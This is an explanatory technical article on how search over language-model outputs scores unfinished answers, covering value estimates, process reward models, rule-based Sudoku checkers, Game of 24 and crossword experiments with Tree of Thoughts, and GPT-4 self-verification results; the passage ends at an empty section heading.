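# Scoring unfinished answers in language-model search, from puzzles to open-ended text

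## What it means to score an unfinished answer

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and in ordinary use it does not go back. Search works around that limit. The model writes several possible next steps, a scoring procedure rates each unfinished attempt, and the model continues from those with the best scores. In the 1950s, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and their colleagues were already describing problem solving as search through a tree of partial solutions. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to GPT-4, and much of the later work on search over text starts from its scheme.

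A search over text has four parts. The *state*, or partial answer, is the task plus everything the model has written towards an answer so far. A *step* is the text that the search adds between two evaluations. The *generator* is the language model that proposes the steps. Papers that borrow from reinforcement learning, which trains models by reward, call it the policy. The *evaluator* is whatever scores or compares states so that the search can pick which to continue.

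Suppose the task is to write a notice of at most 50 words that gives a date, a place, a price and a phone number. The state is this instruction plus the draft so far. If each step is one sentence, the generator might propose four different next sentences, and the evaluator would score the four resulting drafts. A step could also be a single token or an outline of the whole notice. Yao and colleagues recommend steps small enough for the generator to produce varied candidates and big enough for the evaluator to judge, which a single token usually isn't.

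Best-of-n is the simplest way to use an evaluator and is barely a search. The generator writes n answers independently, the evaluator scores each one only once it is complete, and the highest-scoring answer is the output.

Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial answers. At each depth, the generator extends each one in several ways, the evaluator scores all the extended versions, and the search keeps only the top few. It discards the rest permanently, so one bad score early on can make the search lose its best answer.

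Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) can return to a branch it has rarely tried. Each round moves down the tree of states, mostly along branches that have scored well but sometimes along less-visited ones. It adds a new step at the bottom, has the generator continue from there to a finished answer, and passes that answer's score back up to every state on the path. A *rollout* is the completed text that the generator writes from a state to see how it turns out.

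### Valid, finishable, good

A draft of the notice that has used 48 words and given only the date is valid, since it is under the limit. But it can't succeed, because the two remaining words can't hold a place, a price and a phone number. Another draft has all four items after 20 words, in a muddled order. It can still become an acceptable notice, though perhaps not a very good one. An evaluator's score may therefore measure any of three things: whether the state is valid, whether it can still lead to success, and how good the result will be. A program that counts words measures the first perfectly but gives no information about the other two.

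*Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) separates similar roles, using terms from classical search. A state validator rejects partial answers that are already invalid, a goal test decides whether a finished answer counts as a solution, and a heuristic estimates how promising a state is. Some earlier work on search with language models combined the goal test and the heuristic.

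The second question has a strict version and a practical one. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, use the strict version: a state has value 1 if any continuation at all reaches a correct solution, and 0 otherwise. The more common definition takes an average:

V(s) = E[R(y) | s, generator]

Here s is the state, y is the finished answer, R(y) is its reward, and E is the average over all the endings that this generator might write from s. V(s) is the probability of success if R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or the expected quality if R is a quality score. If a correct ending exists but the generator finds it only once in a thousand attempts, the strict definition gives 1 and the average gives 0.001. The average is the useful value for a search that can make only twenty attempts.

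The drawback is that V(s) depends on the model finishing the answer as well as on the text, because a strong model may finish a draft that a weak one would ruin. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Know What You Don't Know* that evaluators usually receive no information about which model will do the finishing. They compared the predictions of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an evaluator trained on mathematics, with how often six models reached the right answer from each partial solution. The predictions were too high, especially for weaker models. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the average gap between predicted and observed success was about 0.10 for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and 0.28 for a Llama model with 1 billion.

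In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) split an evaluator's error into two parts. The first is its error in estimating the success rate of the model whose rollouts supplied the training labels. The second is the difference between that model's true success rate and that of the model now writing the answer. In their tests, the first kind of error scattered around zero on problems like those in the training data. When a weaker model with 2 billion parameters wrote the continuations, the errors shifted upwards. More labels from the original model could reduce the first part but not the second, because they don't measure the new model's success rate.

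A very strong generator creates a different problem. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) describes a solver that succeeds whether its latest step was useful or merely restated the question. Both resulting states have the same high value, which is accurate but doesn't help in choosing between the steps. Setlur and colleagues instead score a step by how much it changes the chance of success, and measure that chance with a second model that is neither so strong nor so weak that every step gets the same score.

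### Fourteen out of twenty

The generator could write too many endings for anyone to compute V(s) exactly, so people usually estimate it from a sample. Suppose the generator writes 20 rollouts from one state and 14 reach the correct answer. The estimate of V(s) is 14/20 = 0.70. Its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 0.10, so a true value anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9 would fit the result reasonably well.

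That range is wide enough to make it hard for a search to compare states. If another state gets 12 successes out of 20, the gap between the two estimates is 0.10, but the standard error of the gap is about 0.15, so the search has little reason to prefer the first state. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) object that standard training for evaluators treats the observed ratio as the true probability, although a second set of rollouts from the same state could easily give a different ratio. Their own training data had only 16 rollouts per state. Their evaluator predicts a probability and a measure of how far to trust it.

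Every error so far has been a sampling error, because a program could compare each ending with a known answer and R was never in doubt. Now suppose the task is to write a short story, and R is a score from 1 to 10 given by a language model acting as judge.

Suppose careful readers would give the endings from state A an average of 6.0 and the endings from state B an average of 6.3. Suppose also that the judge overrates ornate prose by 0.8 points, and that state A leads to ornate endings while state B does not. The judge's averages will then tend towards 6.8 for A and 6.3 for B. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, then with 20 rollouts from each state the search picks the worse state, A, about 85% of the time. With 500 rollouts from each, it picks A practically every time. The extra computation has removed the noise, and the noise was the only thing that ever let B win. (A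 judge that added 0.8 to everything would do no harm here, since the order would stay the same. The damage comes from a bias that differs between states.)

A judge can be consistent without being accurate, like a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy. When Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 score the coherence of short passages from 1 to 10, five times for each passage, the standard deviation of the scores averaged about 0.56. That is fairly consistent, but it doesn't show that the scores were right. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, that additional rollouts can lower accuracy when rewards are imperfect.

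### Where the scores come from

Before language models, people either programmed heuristics, as in Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, or trained models to learn them from data, as in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Yao and colleagues added a third method, asking a general language model in words.

Among programmed evaluators, the most important for text is the *rule-based checker*, an explicit program with no learned judgement, like the word counter above. A *learned evaluator* is a model trained on labels, preferences or outcomes, and its name depends on what it scores. A reward model scores finished answers and is usually trained on human preferences. An outcome reward model also scores only complete solutions, while a process reward model scores each step. A value model takes an unfinished answer and predicts the reward of the finished one. Sometimes an existing value model can be reused.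 PPO-MCTS, a method for steering text as the language model writes it, uses one produced by an earlier round of reinforcement learning.

A *prompted evaluator* needs no training for the task. It can score each state separately, or compare several states and vote for the best. Yao and colleagues used prompted scores even for number puzzles and crosswords, and used votes to evaluate passages of prose, where a score is harder to justify. They present prompting as more flexible than programmed rules and as needing less data than learned models, which seems fair. But a vote gives less information than a score because, as Sharon notes, it only orders the states being compared and cannot rank them against states outside the vote.

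Sharon also groups prompted evaluators with trained ones, because both produce scores from a model fitted to data. Classical search can guarantee an optimal solution when its heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost, but search guided by these scores has no such guarantee. None of the dozen implementations in the paper's table computes its heuristic from an explicit model of the task, even where a program can test the finished answer exactly.

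In search software, the evaluator is often a replaceable component. *TreeThink* (2026), a library for search on mathematical problems, offers reward models and language-model judges. It also offers an option that takes less computation, which is to score text by the probability that the generator assigned to it. Using this score assumes that more probable text is more promising.

### How to tell whether an evaluator is any good

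One way to test an evaluator is to measure how well its scores agree with labels. ProcessBench, a common benchmark, consists of mathematical solutions with the first wrong step marked. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) labels every step before the mark as correct and every later step as incorrect. Some evaluators output a number on an open scale, so their scores need a cut-off before they can be compared with the labels. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the cut-off that gives the best result on one portion of the benchmark, so the reported agreement partly reflects that choice.

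However, search mostly needs scores to rank the candidates correctly. Park and colleagues observe that best-of-n and beam search make the same choices if the scores are rescaled without changing the ranking. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, therefore measured how often an evaluator scores the correct program in a pair above the incorrect one, and how often its top choice from a batch is correct. On grade-school mathematics, GPT-4-Turbo ranked 93.8% of pairs correctly, but its top choice was correct in only 59.8% of batches. Some of those batches may have contained no correct program.

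The most relevant pairs are siblings, which are states that extend the same parent by different steps. *MedCoast* (2026), a system for biomedical questions, trains its evaluator on such pairs because its search compares candidates under one parent. Beam search requires more of an evaluator because it pools the children of different parents. Setlur and colleagues give an example in which a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 outranks a step that raises it by 0.20, only because the first started from a better state. Whether that ranking is a mistake depends on the search budget. The state reached by the first step is still more likely to succeed, but the other may lead to a route that the search would otherwise lose.

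Some uses require accurate scores as well as the right order. Park and colleagues used the predicted chance of success to decide how many answers to sample for each question. With the evaluator's raw, overconfident scores, the small Llama model sampled only about one answer per question and got 23% of MATH500 right, compared with 48% when it sampled the full 64. With corrected scores, it got 46% right using about two thirds of the full number of samples.

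The most important measure of an evaluator is how much it improves the final answers when the generator and the search stay the same. Gains can be small. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), three ways of training an evaluator gave average best-of-n accuracies of 72.1%, 73.4% and 74.4% on the same test. Cinquin and colleagues compared search procedures on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and its matching process reward model. Best-of-8 got 72.7% right, beam search at most 71.9% and MCTS 71.2%, and both searches used more compute. At least one of the eight sampled answers was correct 79.8% of the time, so a better evaluator could have raised best-of-8 accuracy. The evaluator's scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with correctness near the end of a solution but only 0.37 ten steps earlier, when beam search has to rely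 on them.

That is one pairing of models, and a small one by current standards. But Chen and colleagues had reached a compatible result by simulating evaluators of known accuracy. Tree search began to beat plain re-ranking of complete answers only when the evaluator was about 90% accurate.

### When nothing counts as winning

All of these tests depend at some point on a known answer. Open-ended text, which has many acceptable forms and no agreed test of success, has no such answer. Wei and colleagues report that search often improves on ordinary decoding by 10–40% in mathematics and programming, but typically only marginally on open-ended text.

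One problem is that R is itself an estimate. A value model for stories learns to predict a judge's score, so it adds its own errors to the judge's, and there is no final result to correct either.

Another difficulty is that many different endings would be acceptable. A step in a proof can be objectively wrong, and an annotator can mark it. But two openings for a wedding speech may both be fine, and then the label in a preference dataset records which one somebody happened to like. Sharon concludes that pruning in creative writing removes branches that ranked lower but aren't necessarily invalid. The search may therefore discard a speech as good as the one it keeps.

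The value of a step may also depend on text that has not been written yet. If a story mentions a locked door on its first page, that sentence may be useful setup or a waste, depending on whether anyone opens the door later. Rollouts help a little, because the evaluator can read some possible continuations. But each continuation is only what this particular generator would write, and a weak generator may leave the door out of every one, which makes a good sentence look bad.

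## Sudoku, where the rules can be written as a program

In standard Sudoku, the player completes a 9×9 grid so that each row, each column and each of the nine 3×3 blocks contains every digit from 1 to 9. A few lines of code can find a repeated digit, so the evaluator can be a rule-based checker. In *Large Language Model Guided Tree-of-Thought*, Long (2023) built a solver that combines such a checker with OpenAI's language model gpt-3.5-turbo. This solver is separate from Yao and colleagues' system, which has a similar name.

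### Four modules around the model

The solver holds a conversation of up to 100 rounds with the language model. In each round, a module called the prompter agent sends the model the original puzzle and the current board and requests only the next step, which may fill one or more cells. The model must reply in JSON, a structured format, so that a program can easily extract the new board.

The checker module then classifies the board as a correct finished solution, a valid partial solution or an invalid one. A correct finished solution ends the search. The memory module stores the conversation and a tree of the boards the model has produced, so the search can go back to any of them.

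The controller decides where the search continues. If a board is invalid, the search returns to its parent, the board that the model was extending. If a board is valid but the search has explored more than five of its children without finding a solution, it gives up on that board and returns to its parent. Long set this limit in advance.

The checker cannot rank two valid boards, so what the search tries, and in what order, depends heavily on the language model's proposals. Long expected these proposals to be good because such models' training text includes many solved Sudokus.

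### Thirty small puzzles

Long tested the solver on ten puzzles at each of three sizes: 3×3, 4×4 and 5×5. The stated rule covered only rows and columns, so the puzzles were Latin squares, which are simpler than Sudoku. Three baselines used the same language model without search. The zero-shot baseline gave the model only the puzzle, the one-shot baseline added a worked solution of a 3×3 puzzle, and the few-shot baseline added several worked examples.

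With search, the model solved 10, 9 and 8 of the ten puzzles at the three sizes, from smallest to largest. The one-shot and few-shot baselines solved about half of the 4×4 and 5×5 puzzles, and the zero-shot baseline did worst at every size. Long reports improvements of 80% and 60% on the two larger sizes. These are relative improvements, from about 5 puzzles to 9 and from about 5 to 8.

These results are from 2023 and are little guide to current models. Even then, they were a weak test of the checker. If two methods each solved 70% of such puzzles on average, a gap of four or more puzzles out of ten would still appear by chance about 8% of the time. The search also had up to 100 requests per puzzle and an exact test of every board, while the baselines had neither.

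Long did not compare the method with best-of-n, with the model writing 100 complete solutions and the checker picking out a correct one. Even if the model had only a 5% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt, at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the gain came from checking partial boards rather than finished ones.

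In *Generating Chain-of-Thoughts with a Pairwise-Comparison Approach to Searching for the Most Promising*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2024) reused the thirty puzzles with a later version of the same model. Their search also uses a rule to remove boards with repeated digits, but the language model chooses which boards to extend by comparing them in pairs. Averaged over three runs, their best version solved 100% of the 3×3 puzzles and 63.3% at each of the larger sizes. The 63.3% is below Long's 90% and 80%, but the prompts and search budgets differed too much to attribute the gap to the pairwise comparisons. A majority vote over 15 complete answers solved 50.0% of the 4×4 puzzles and 16.7% of the 5×5 ones. This is close to the comparison missing from Long's tests, except that a vote discards a correct answer that appears only once, which a checker would find.

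### A legal digit that ruins the board

Long suspected that the solver's failures came from the controller, which cannot tell whether a partly filled board still has a solution. His own example of a 4×4 puzzle shows the problem:

```
3 . . 2
1 . 3 .
. 1 . 3
4 . . 1
```

Row 1 lacks 1 and 4. Column 2 already has a 1, so the digit in row 1, column 2 has to be 4. Suppose the model instead writes a 4 in row 2, column 2. No digit repeats in that row or column, so the checker passes the board. But row 1, column 2 now has no legal digit, because its row already has 2 and 3 and its column already has 1 and 4. Row 2, column 4 has no legal digit either, because only a 4 would fit its column and its row already has one.

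The mistake can stay hidden for a long time. From here the model could fill five more cells, all with the right digits, and every board on the way would pass:

```
3 . 1 2
1 4 3 .
2 1 4 3
4 3 2 1
```

This board has 14 of its 16 cells filled and breaks no rule, but filling the last two cells would break one. An evaluator that counted filled cells would rate it as almost solved.

Only the controller can get the search out of the branch below a mistake, and it does so by using up attempts. If each step fills one cell and the controller allows five children per board, the first three levels below the mistake can take up to 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 rounds, which exceeds Long's limit of 100. The search takes fewer rounds when a step breaks a rule, because it goes no further down that branch.

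A better checker would catch the 4 immediately. Van Beek (2006), in *Backtracking Search Algorithms*, calls this state a local inconsistency, meaning that the filled cells satisfy the rules but leave some other cell impossible to fill. To find one, a program can list the legal digits for each empty cell and reject the board if any list is empty. On the opening board of Long's puzzle, a single digit can be written in 12 ways without breaking a rule. Four of these are wrong, and this test would reject all four because each leaves some cell without a legal digit.

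*Tree of Thought (ToT) example*, a demonstration of Long's method for the LangChain software library, uses the same puzzle. Its checker would reject the 4 too, but only because it compares every board with a stored copy of the solution. This comparison gives the search exactly the information it needs, but it works only for a puzzle somebody has already solved. Even an exact rule depends on the code that reads the model's text. In the printed run, the checker also rejected three boards whose new digits were right, because the model had left out some commas.

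### Why a broken rule settles the matter

Suppose a row contains two 4s. The solver only adds digits, so every later board will also contain both 4s, and none can be a solution. V(s) is therefore exactly 0, whichever model fills in the rest, and the search can discard the board without losing a solution.

This depends on two conditions. First, the search must never change a filled cell, because erasing one of the 4s might fix the board. Second, the checker must use a rule that stays broken once a board breaks it. "No row contains the same digit twice" qualifies, but "every row contains all the digits" doesn't, because every row breaks it until the search fills the last cell. The two rules are equivalent on a full board, so the checker can safely use the first one on unfinished boards. Likewise, a 51-word draft of the 50-word notice can no longer pass, but a shorter draft without a phone number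 may still get one.

The controller's limit on children is unsafe in this sense, because the search will abandon a valid board that is one digit away from the solution if the model's few attempts all miss that digit. Classical backtracking, as van Beek describes it, tries every possible value for the chosen cell before going back, so it will find a solution if there is one or prove that there is none. Long's search samples only a few suggestions from a language model, so it can't reliably do either.

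### Checking a solution and completing one

According to Long, people can write a rule-based checker for any problem that has an explicit polynomial-time algorithm for checking whether a solution is correct. In polynomial time, the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Besides Sudoku, Long's examples include solving equations and factoring polynomials.

A program can check a finished Sudoku board against the rules, and it can find repeated digits on a partial board just as quickly. But a search also has to determine whether a partial board has a solution. A partial board is itself a Sudoku puzzle with more of the digits given, so answering that question in general means solving Sudoku.

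Yato and Seta (2003), in *Complexity and Completeness of Finding Another Solution and Its Application to Puzzles*, proved that Sudoku, which they call Number Place, is NP-complete when generalised to n²×n² grids for any n. A polynomial-time method for an NP-complete problem would yield one for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Long's test puzzles had no block rule, which makes them partial Latin squares. Deciding whether a partial Latin square can be completed is also NP-complete, a result that *An analogue of Ryser's Theorem for partial Sudoku squares* (2011) credits to Colbourn.

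Published Sudokus have exactly one solution, but that guarantee probably doesn't make a fast general method possible. *Playing Games with Algorithms* cites a theorem of Valiant and Vazirani under which a polynomial-time method for uniquely solvable Sudokus would imply RP = NP, roughly that randomised programs could solve every problem in NP quickly. Listing the legal digits for each cell is fast and catches many dead ends, but no fast test can catch every dead end on grids of every size unless NP-complete problems can be solved quickly.

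Long uses the same hardness result to argue for his method. If the solver could handle generalised Sudoku, it could in principle handle many other problems, though perhaps only with an exponential number of rounds. This is correct in theory, but success on grids of at most 25 cells is hardly evidence that the solver can do so.

NP-completeness describes how the work grows with the size of the grid, so it doesn't make a small puzzle hard. *When Natural Variables Are Not Enough* (2026), a paper on teaching with Sudoku, distinguishes the generalised family from the fixed 9×9 puzzle. In Long's 4×4 example, each row is missing two digits, which can be placed in two ways. That gives 16 ways to complete all four rows, few enough for a person to check by hand.

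A 9×9 grid is too large for such a list, but a program can still search it. In *Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle*, Norvig (2006) describes a hard puzzle that still had about 4.6 × 10³⁸ combinations of digits after the first round of deductions. Whenever his program writes a digit, it removes that digit from the options of every other cell in the same row, column or block. If a cell has no options left, or a row, column or block has no cell left for some digit, the program rejects the board. It solved the puzzle after considering only 25 possibilities. On 95 hard puzzles it took 0.04 seconds on average. In rare cases it took much longer, and the slowest of a million random grids took 189 seconds.

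At the sizes Long tested, a program could determine whether any board still had a solution by trying to solve it, but this would also make the language model unnecessary. Long thought that guidance from a language model was very likely to make the search much more efficient than brute force, but his experiments didn't compare the two. Sudoku is useful here as a test because a researcher can work out the correct evaluation of every state and see where the evaluator fell short.

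### When rules are hard to write

Long considers the hand-written checker a limitation because its logic is specific to Sudoku, so other problems would need their own checkers. Where rules are hard to write, as for checking a mathematical proof, he suggests training a neural network to classify partial answers as valid or invalid. He also proposes training a controller to use the most recent boards and the checker's results to decide whether to continue or go back, and how far. Its reward would be +1 for a solved puzzle and −1 for a failure. Long expected the controller to do better than his fixed rules, but he tested neither it nor the neural-network checker.

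Using a trained checker would also remove the guarantee that discarding a board is safe. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects 5% of good boards, and the solution takes eight steps because the 4×4 puzzle has eight empty cells. If the errors are independent, a correct sequence of boards survives all eight checks only about 66% of the time. The search may get around a rejection by filling the cells in a different order, but if the network tends to misjudge a certain kind of board, it may reject that kind on every route. The checker can also accept a wrong grid as finished. Because the search stops at the first finished board the checker accepts, the solver would then return that grid.

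## Game of 24 and crosswords, where a language model replaces the exact check

In Game of 24, the player must make 24 from four whole numbers, using each exactly once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and brackets. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). A solver can build the answer in three steps, each replacing two numbers with their result. Yao and colleagues used the puzzle to test Tree of Thoughts. They had GPT-4 judge every unfinished attempt because they wanted a method that would also work on problems whose rules nobody can write down. But a short program can judge every unfinished attempt at this puzzle perfectly, so we can compare GPT-4's judgements with the correct ones.

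### At most 108 calculations

Whether an attempt can still succeed depends only on the numbers that remain. Suppose there are three. They form three pairs, and each pair a and b gives at most six results: a + b, a × b, a − b, b − a, a ÷ b and b ÷ a. That makes 18 ways to get from three numbers to two. The last two numbers again give at most six results, so a program has at most 18 × 6 = 108 calculations to try. If one of them gives 24, the state can still succeed. If none does, it can't. (The program should use exact fractions, because some solutions pass through them: 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) is 24.)

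In the earlier example of 4, 9, 10 and 13, the step 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 4, 4 and 10, which can make 24 as (10 − 4) × 4. The step 4 + 9 = 13 leaves 10, 13 and 13, and none of the 108 possible calculations with those numbers gives 24. The sum 10 + 13 = 23 looks close, but the other 13 must still be used. Both steps are legal, so a checker that only looked for broken rules would pass both, just as Long's Sudoku checker passed the 4 that made the board unsolvable.

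Four numbers form six pairs, so there are at most 36 first steps and 36 × 108 = 3,888 calculations in the whole puzzle. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, only seven of the 36 first steps can still lead to 24, and none of those seven combines the 4 with the 9. A generator that chose its first step at random would make this puzzle unsolvable about four times in five.

### Sure, likely or impossible

In each round of the Tree of Thoughts search, GPT-4 lists possible next steps and the numbers each would leave. GPT-4 then evaluates every resulting state, and the search keeps the best five. After three rounds, GPT-4 writes out the complete expression.

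The evaluation prompt gives GPT-4 eight worked examples, followed by the remaining numbers. GPT-4 tries a few calculations and ends with a label, which is "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" in the paper, though the code uses "likely" instead of "maybe". The search runs this prompt three times for each state and adds up the values of the three labels. Hugging Face's *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025), a tutorial that reproduces the prompts and the scoring rule, gives these values as 20 for "sure", 1 for "likely" and 0.001 for "impossible", so the score ranges from 0.003 to 60.

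The tutorial calls these values ad hoc, and they have a large effect on the ranking. One "sure" and two "impossible" labels add up to 20.002, while three "likely" labels add up to 3. A single mistaken "sure" can thus rank a dead state above one that GPT-4 labeled "likely" all three times. Giving "sure" so much weight makes sense if GPT-4 uses it only after finding a calculation that works, because one correct calculation proves that 24 can be reached, and failing to find one doesn't prove that it can't. It makes less sense if GPT-4 gets its arithmetic wrong. *interwhen* (2026), a framework for checking models' reasoning while they write, has a version of the prompt that scores the labels 9 for "sure", 7 for "likely", 5 for "possible" and 1 for "impossible". If a search summed three of those scores, three "likely" labels would beat one "sure" and two "impossible" by 21 to 11.

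The middle label, "likely", doesn't mean much in the original prompt either. Its two examples are 5, 7, 8 and 5, 6, 6, and the worked reasoning for both is that 24 has not turned up yet but the numbers are "within a reasonable range". But 5 × 6 − 6 is 24, and no combination of 5, 7 and 8 gives 24, so the prompt teaches GPT-4 to give the same label to numbers that can make 24 and numbers that can't.

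The evaluator receives only the remaining numbers, so it also can't notice an arithmetic mistake in the step that produced them. Such a mistake can be caught only at the end, when GPT-4 judges, in response to a second prompt, whether the complete expression is correct. A program could do this final check without errors.

### From 4% to 74%

The test used puzzles 901 to 1,000 from a list ordered by how long people take to solve them. According to the Hugging Face page for the dataset, people solve 80–90% of the puzzles in this part of the list, typically in 10 to 15 seconds. The list has more than 250 harder puzzles after these.

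GPT-4 solved 4% of the puzzles using chain of thought, in which it wrote out its reasoning and gave a single answer. Tree of Thoughts solved 45% when the search kept only the best state at each step and 74% when it kept five. Yao and colleagues also included the comparison missing from Long's Sudoku tests. They took 100 chain-of-thought answers per puzzle and counted the puzzle as solved if any was right, which gave 49%. The search that kept five states therefore did better with a fallible evaluator at every step than 100 complete attempts did with a perfect check at the end.

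One run on 100 puzzles has a standard error of about four percentage points. Yao (2023) reports in *tree of thought llm*, the code published with the paper, that a rerun scored 69%, and attributes the difference to randomness in GPT-4's output. The gap between 45% and 74% is too large for such randomness to explain.

With the weaker GPT-3.5 in both roles, the search solved only 19%. When Yao and colleagues mixed the two models, GPT-4's proposals with GPT-3.5's evaluations solved 64%, and GPT-3.5's proposals with GPT-4's evaluations solved 31%. Compared with using GPT-4 in both roles, the weaker evaluator lowered the success rate by 10 points and the weaker generator lowered it by 43. At least for these models, most of the difficulty was in proposing a good step.

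These figures date from 2023. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026), a search method, reaches 81% on 100 games using about 15,300 tokens.

### The crossword word that looked like a typo

Yao and colleagues also tried 5×5 crosswords, with five clues across and five down. Here a program can check only part of a state. It can confirm that crossing words agree on their shared letter, and with a word list it can tell whether any word fits a pattern such as T_S_S. But no short program can tell whether a word answers its clue, because that depends on meaning.

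The search was depth-first and filled in one word at a time. At each state, GPT-4 judged whether each remaining clue could still be filled, given the letters already in place. If it labelled any clue impossible, the search dropped the state and backtracked. This was a stricter use of the labels than in Game of 24, where a poor label only lowered a state's rank, and the state could still survive if the other candidates were weak.

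GPT-4 rejected "agend", for example, an old form of "agendum", because it mistook the word for a misspelling of "agenda". The evaluator was weakest on rare words, which small crosswords often need because few common words fit together in so tight a grid. Repeating the evaluation would hardly have helped, because a model that fails to recognize a word is likely to reject it every time. Yao and colleagues suggest letting the model look such words up.

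When the search ran without pruning on the same 20 puzzles, with the same limit of 100 steps, the share of correct words fell from 60% to 41.5% and the number of puzzles solved fell from four to one. Yet during this search it came across the right solution to four puzzles, three of which the pruned search had failed to solve. So the evaluator's rejections saved far more effort than they wasted, but they also kept the search from reaching some solutions, as a trained Sudoku checker's wrong rejections would.

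The search without pruning found four solutions but returned only one, because it could not reliably tell whether a finished grid was correct and simply returned the deepest state it had reached. The pruned search found seven solutions and returned four, for the same reason. Long's solver never lost a solution this way, because its checker stopped the search at the first correct board.

### GPT-4 marking its own answers

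Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, tested GPT-4 as a judge of complete answers on tasks where a program can tell with certainty whether an answer is right. The first task was Game of 24, with the same 100 puzzles. The second was graph colouring, which requires colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. The third was Blocksworld, where the model lists the moves that rearrange stacked blocks. They also used Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same structure but disguises the names of the objects and actions.

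In the self-critique condition, GPT-4 proposed an answer, then judged in response to a separate prompt whether it was correct. If GPT-4 accepted the answer, the process stopped. Otherwise, its criticism and all the earlier attempts went into the next prompt, and it tried again, for up to 15 rounds. Stechly and colleagues then replaced GPT-4's check with an exact program. One version of the program returned only whether the answer was right, and another also identified the first error. Finally, they removed the feedback, gave GPT-4 the original question 15 times, and used the program to pick out any correct answer.

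| Task | One answer | GPT-4 as judge | Exact judge, right or wrong only | Exact judge, first error named | 15 fresh answers, exact judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Self-critique lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks and raised it on the fourth, Blocksworld, though an exact judge raised it more. The drop on Game of 24 was only two puzzles out of a hundred, which could easily be chance, but the gap between 3% with GPT-4 as judge and 36% with a program as judge is too large to be chance.

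A second set of measurements gives GPT-4's error rates as a judge. A false negative is a correct answer it rejected, and a false positive is a wrong answer it accepted.

| Task | False negatives | False positives | Accuracy as a judge | Accuracy if it had rejected everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 20.7% | 10.4% | 87.0% | 74.9% |
| Graph colouring | 95.8% | 6.5% | 72.4% | 76.4% |
| Blocksworld | 15.5% | 18.6% | 71.8% | 69.0% |
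| Mystery Blocksworld | 97.1% | 0.5% | 79.6% | 79.4% |

The last column follows from the share of wrong answers in each test. On graph colouring, GPT-4's accuracy was 72.4%, lower than the 76.4% that a judge would have scored by rejecting every answer. GPT-4 rejected 113 of the 118 correct colourings, and its criticisms often cited connections that were not in the graph. It did much better on Game of 24, but it sometimes calculated the right total and still marked the answer wrong. When Stechly and colleagues gave it only correct expressions, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but accepted 79.1%.

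Those error rates don't fully explain why self-critique did so badly on Game of 24. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of being right, then with GPT-4's rates of false positives and false negatives, the process would end with a correct answer about a quarter of the time, far above the observed 3%. Part of the shortfall must come from puzzles that GPT-4 hardly ever solves, since even with an exact judge, 15 fresh attempts solved only 28% of puzzles, not the 54% expected if the chances were independent. The rest may come from the criticisms. Stechly and colleagues argue that misleading feedback can steer later attempts away from the right answer.

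They conclude that the improvements come mostly from having enough guesses and a sound verifier, meaning one that accepts only correct answers, and that the content of the feedback matters little. Their results support this on three of the tasks. On Blocksworld, however, naming the first error raised accuracy from 60% to 87%, while even 25 fresh answers reached only 72%, so precise and truthful criticism seems to have helped a good deal there.

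### Does a heuristic have to be right?

Tree of Thoughts raised the success rate from 4% to 74% even though GPT-4 was an unreliable judge. Yao and colleagues explain that evaluations of states "only need to be approximately helpful for decision making". In Sharon's terms, the labels on unfinished states are a heuristic and not a goal test.

A promising state only has to rank among the best five to stay in the beam. Suppose that 20% of the time, GPT-4 scores a good state too low for the search to keep it. A single route to 24 must pass two such judgements, after the first and second steps, so it survives 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. If a puzzle has three separate routes and the errors are independent, at least one survives about 95% of the time. A bad state with a good label usually does no harm beyond taking up one of the five places for a round or two.

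Stechly and colleagues used GPT-4 differently, to decide when to stop, so a false positive became the final answer. They put Tree of Thoughts in a separate group from the self-critique methods they tested. Their error rates are still informative about Tree of Thoughts, because judging three remaining numbers can take 108 calculations, compared with one for a finished expression. GPT-4 misjudged 13% of the finished expressions and was probably worse at judging unfinished ones, but the Tree of Thoughts search still benefited from its labels.

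The reply is weaker where the labels do more than rank states. In the crosswords, an evaluator that was only approximately right could discard the only route to the solution. At the last step of Game of 24, the search relied on GPT-4 to recognise a correct expression, though a program would have been cheaper and more reliable. The sensible design for such puzzles is therefore to have the model rank unfinished states and a program test finished ones.

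### Training an evaluator on its own lookahead

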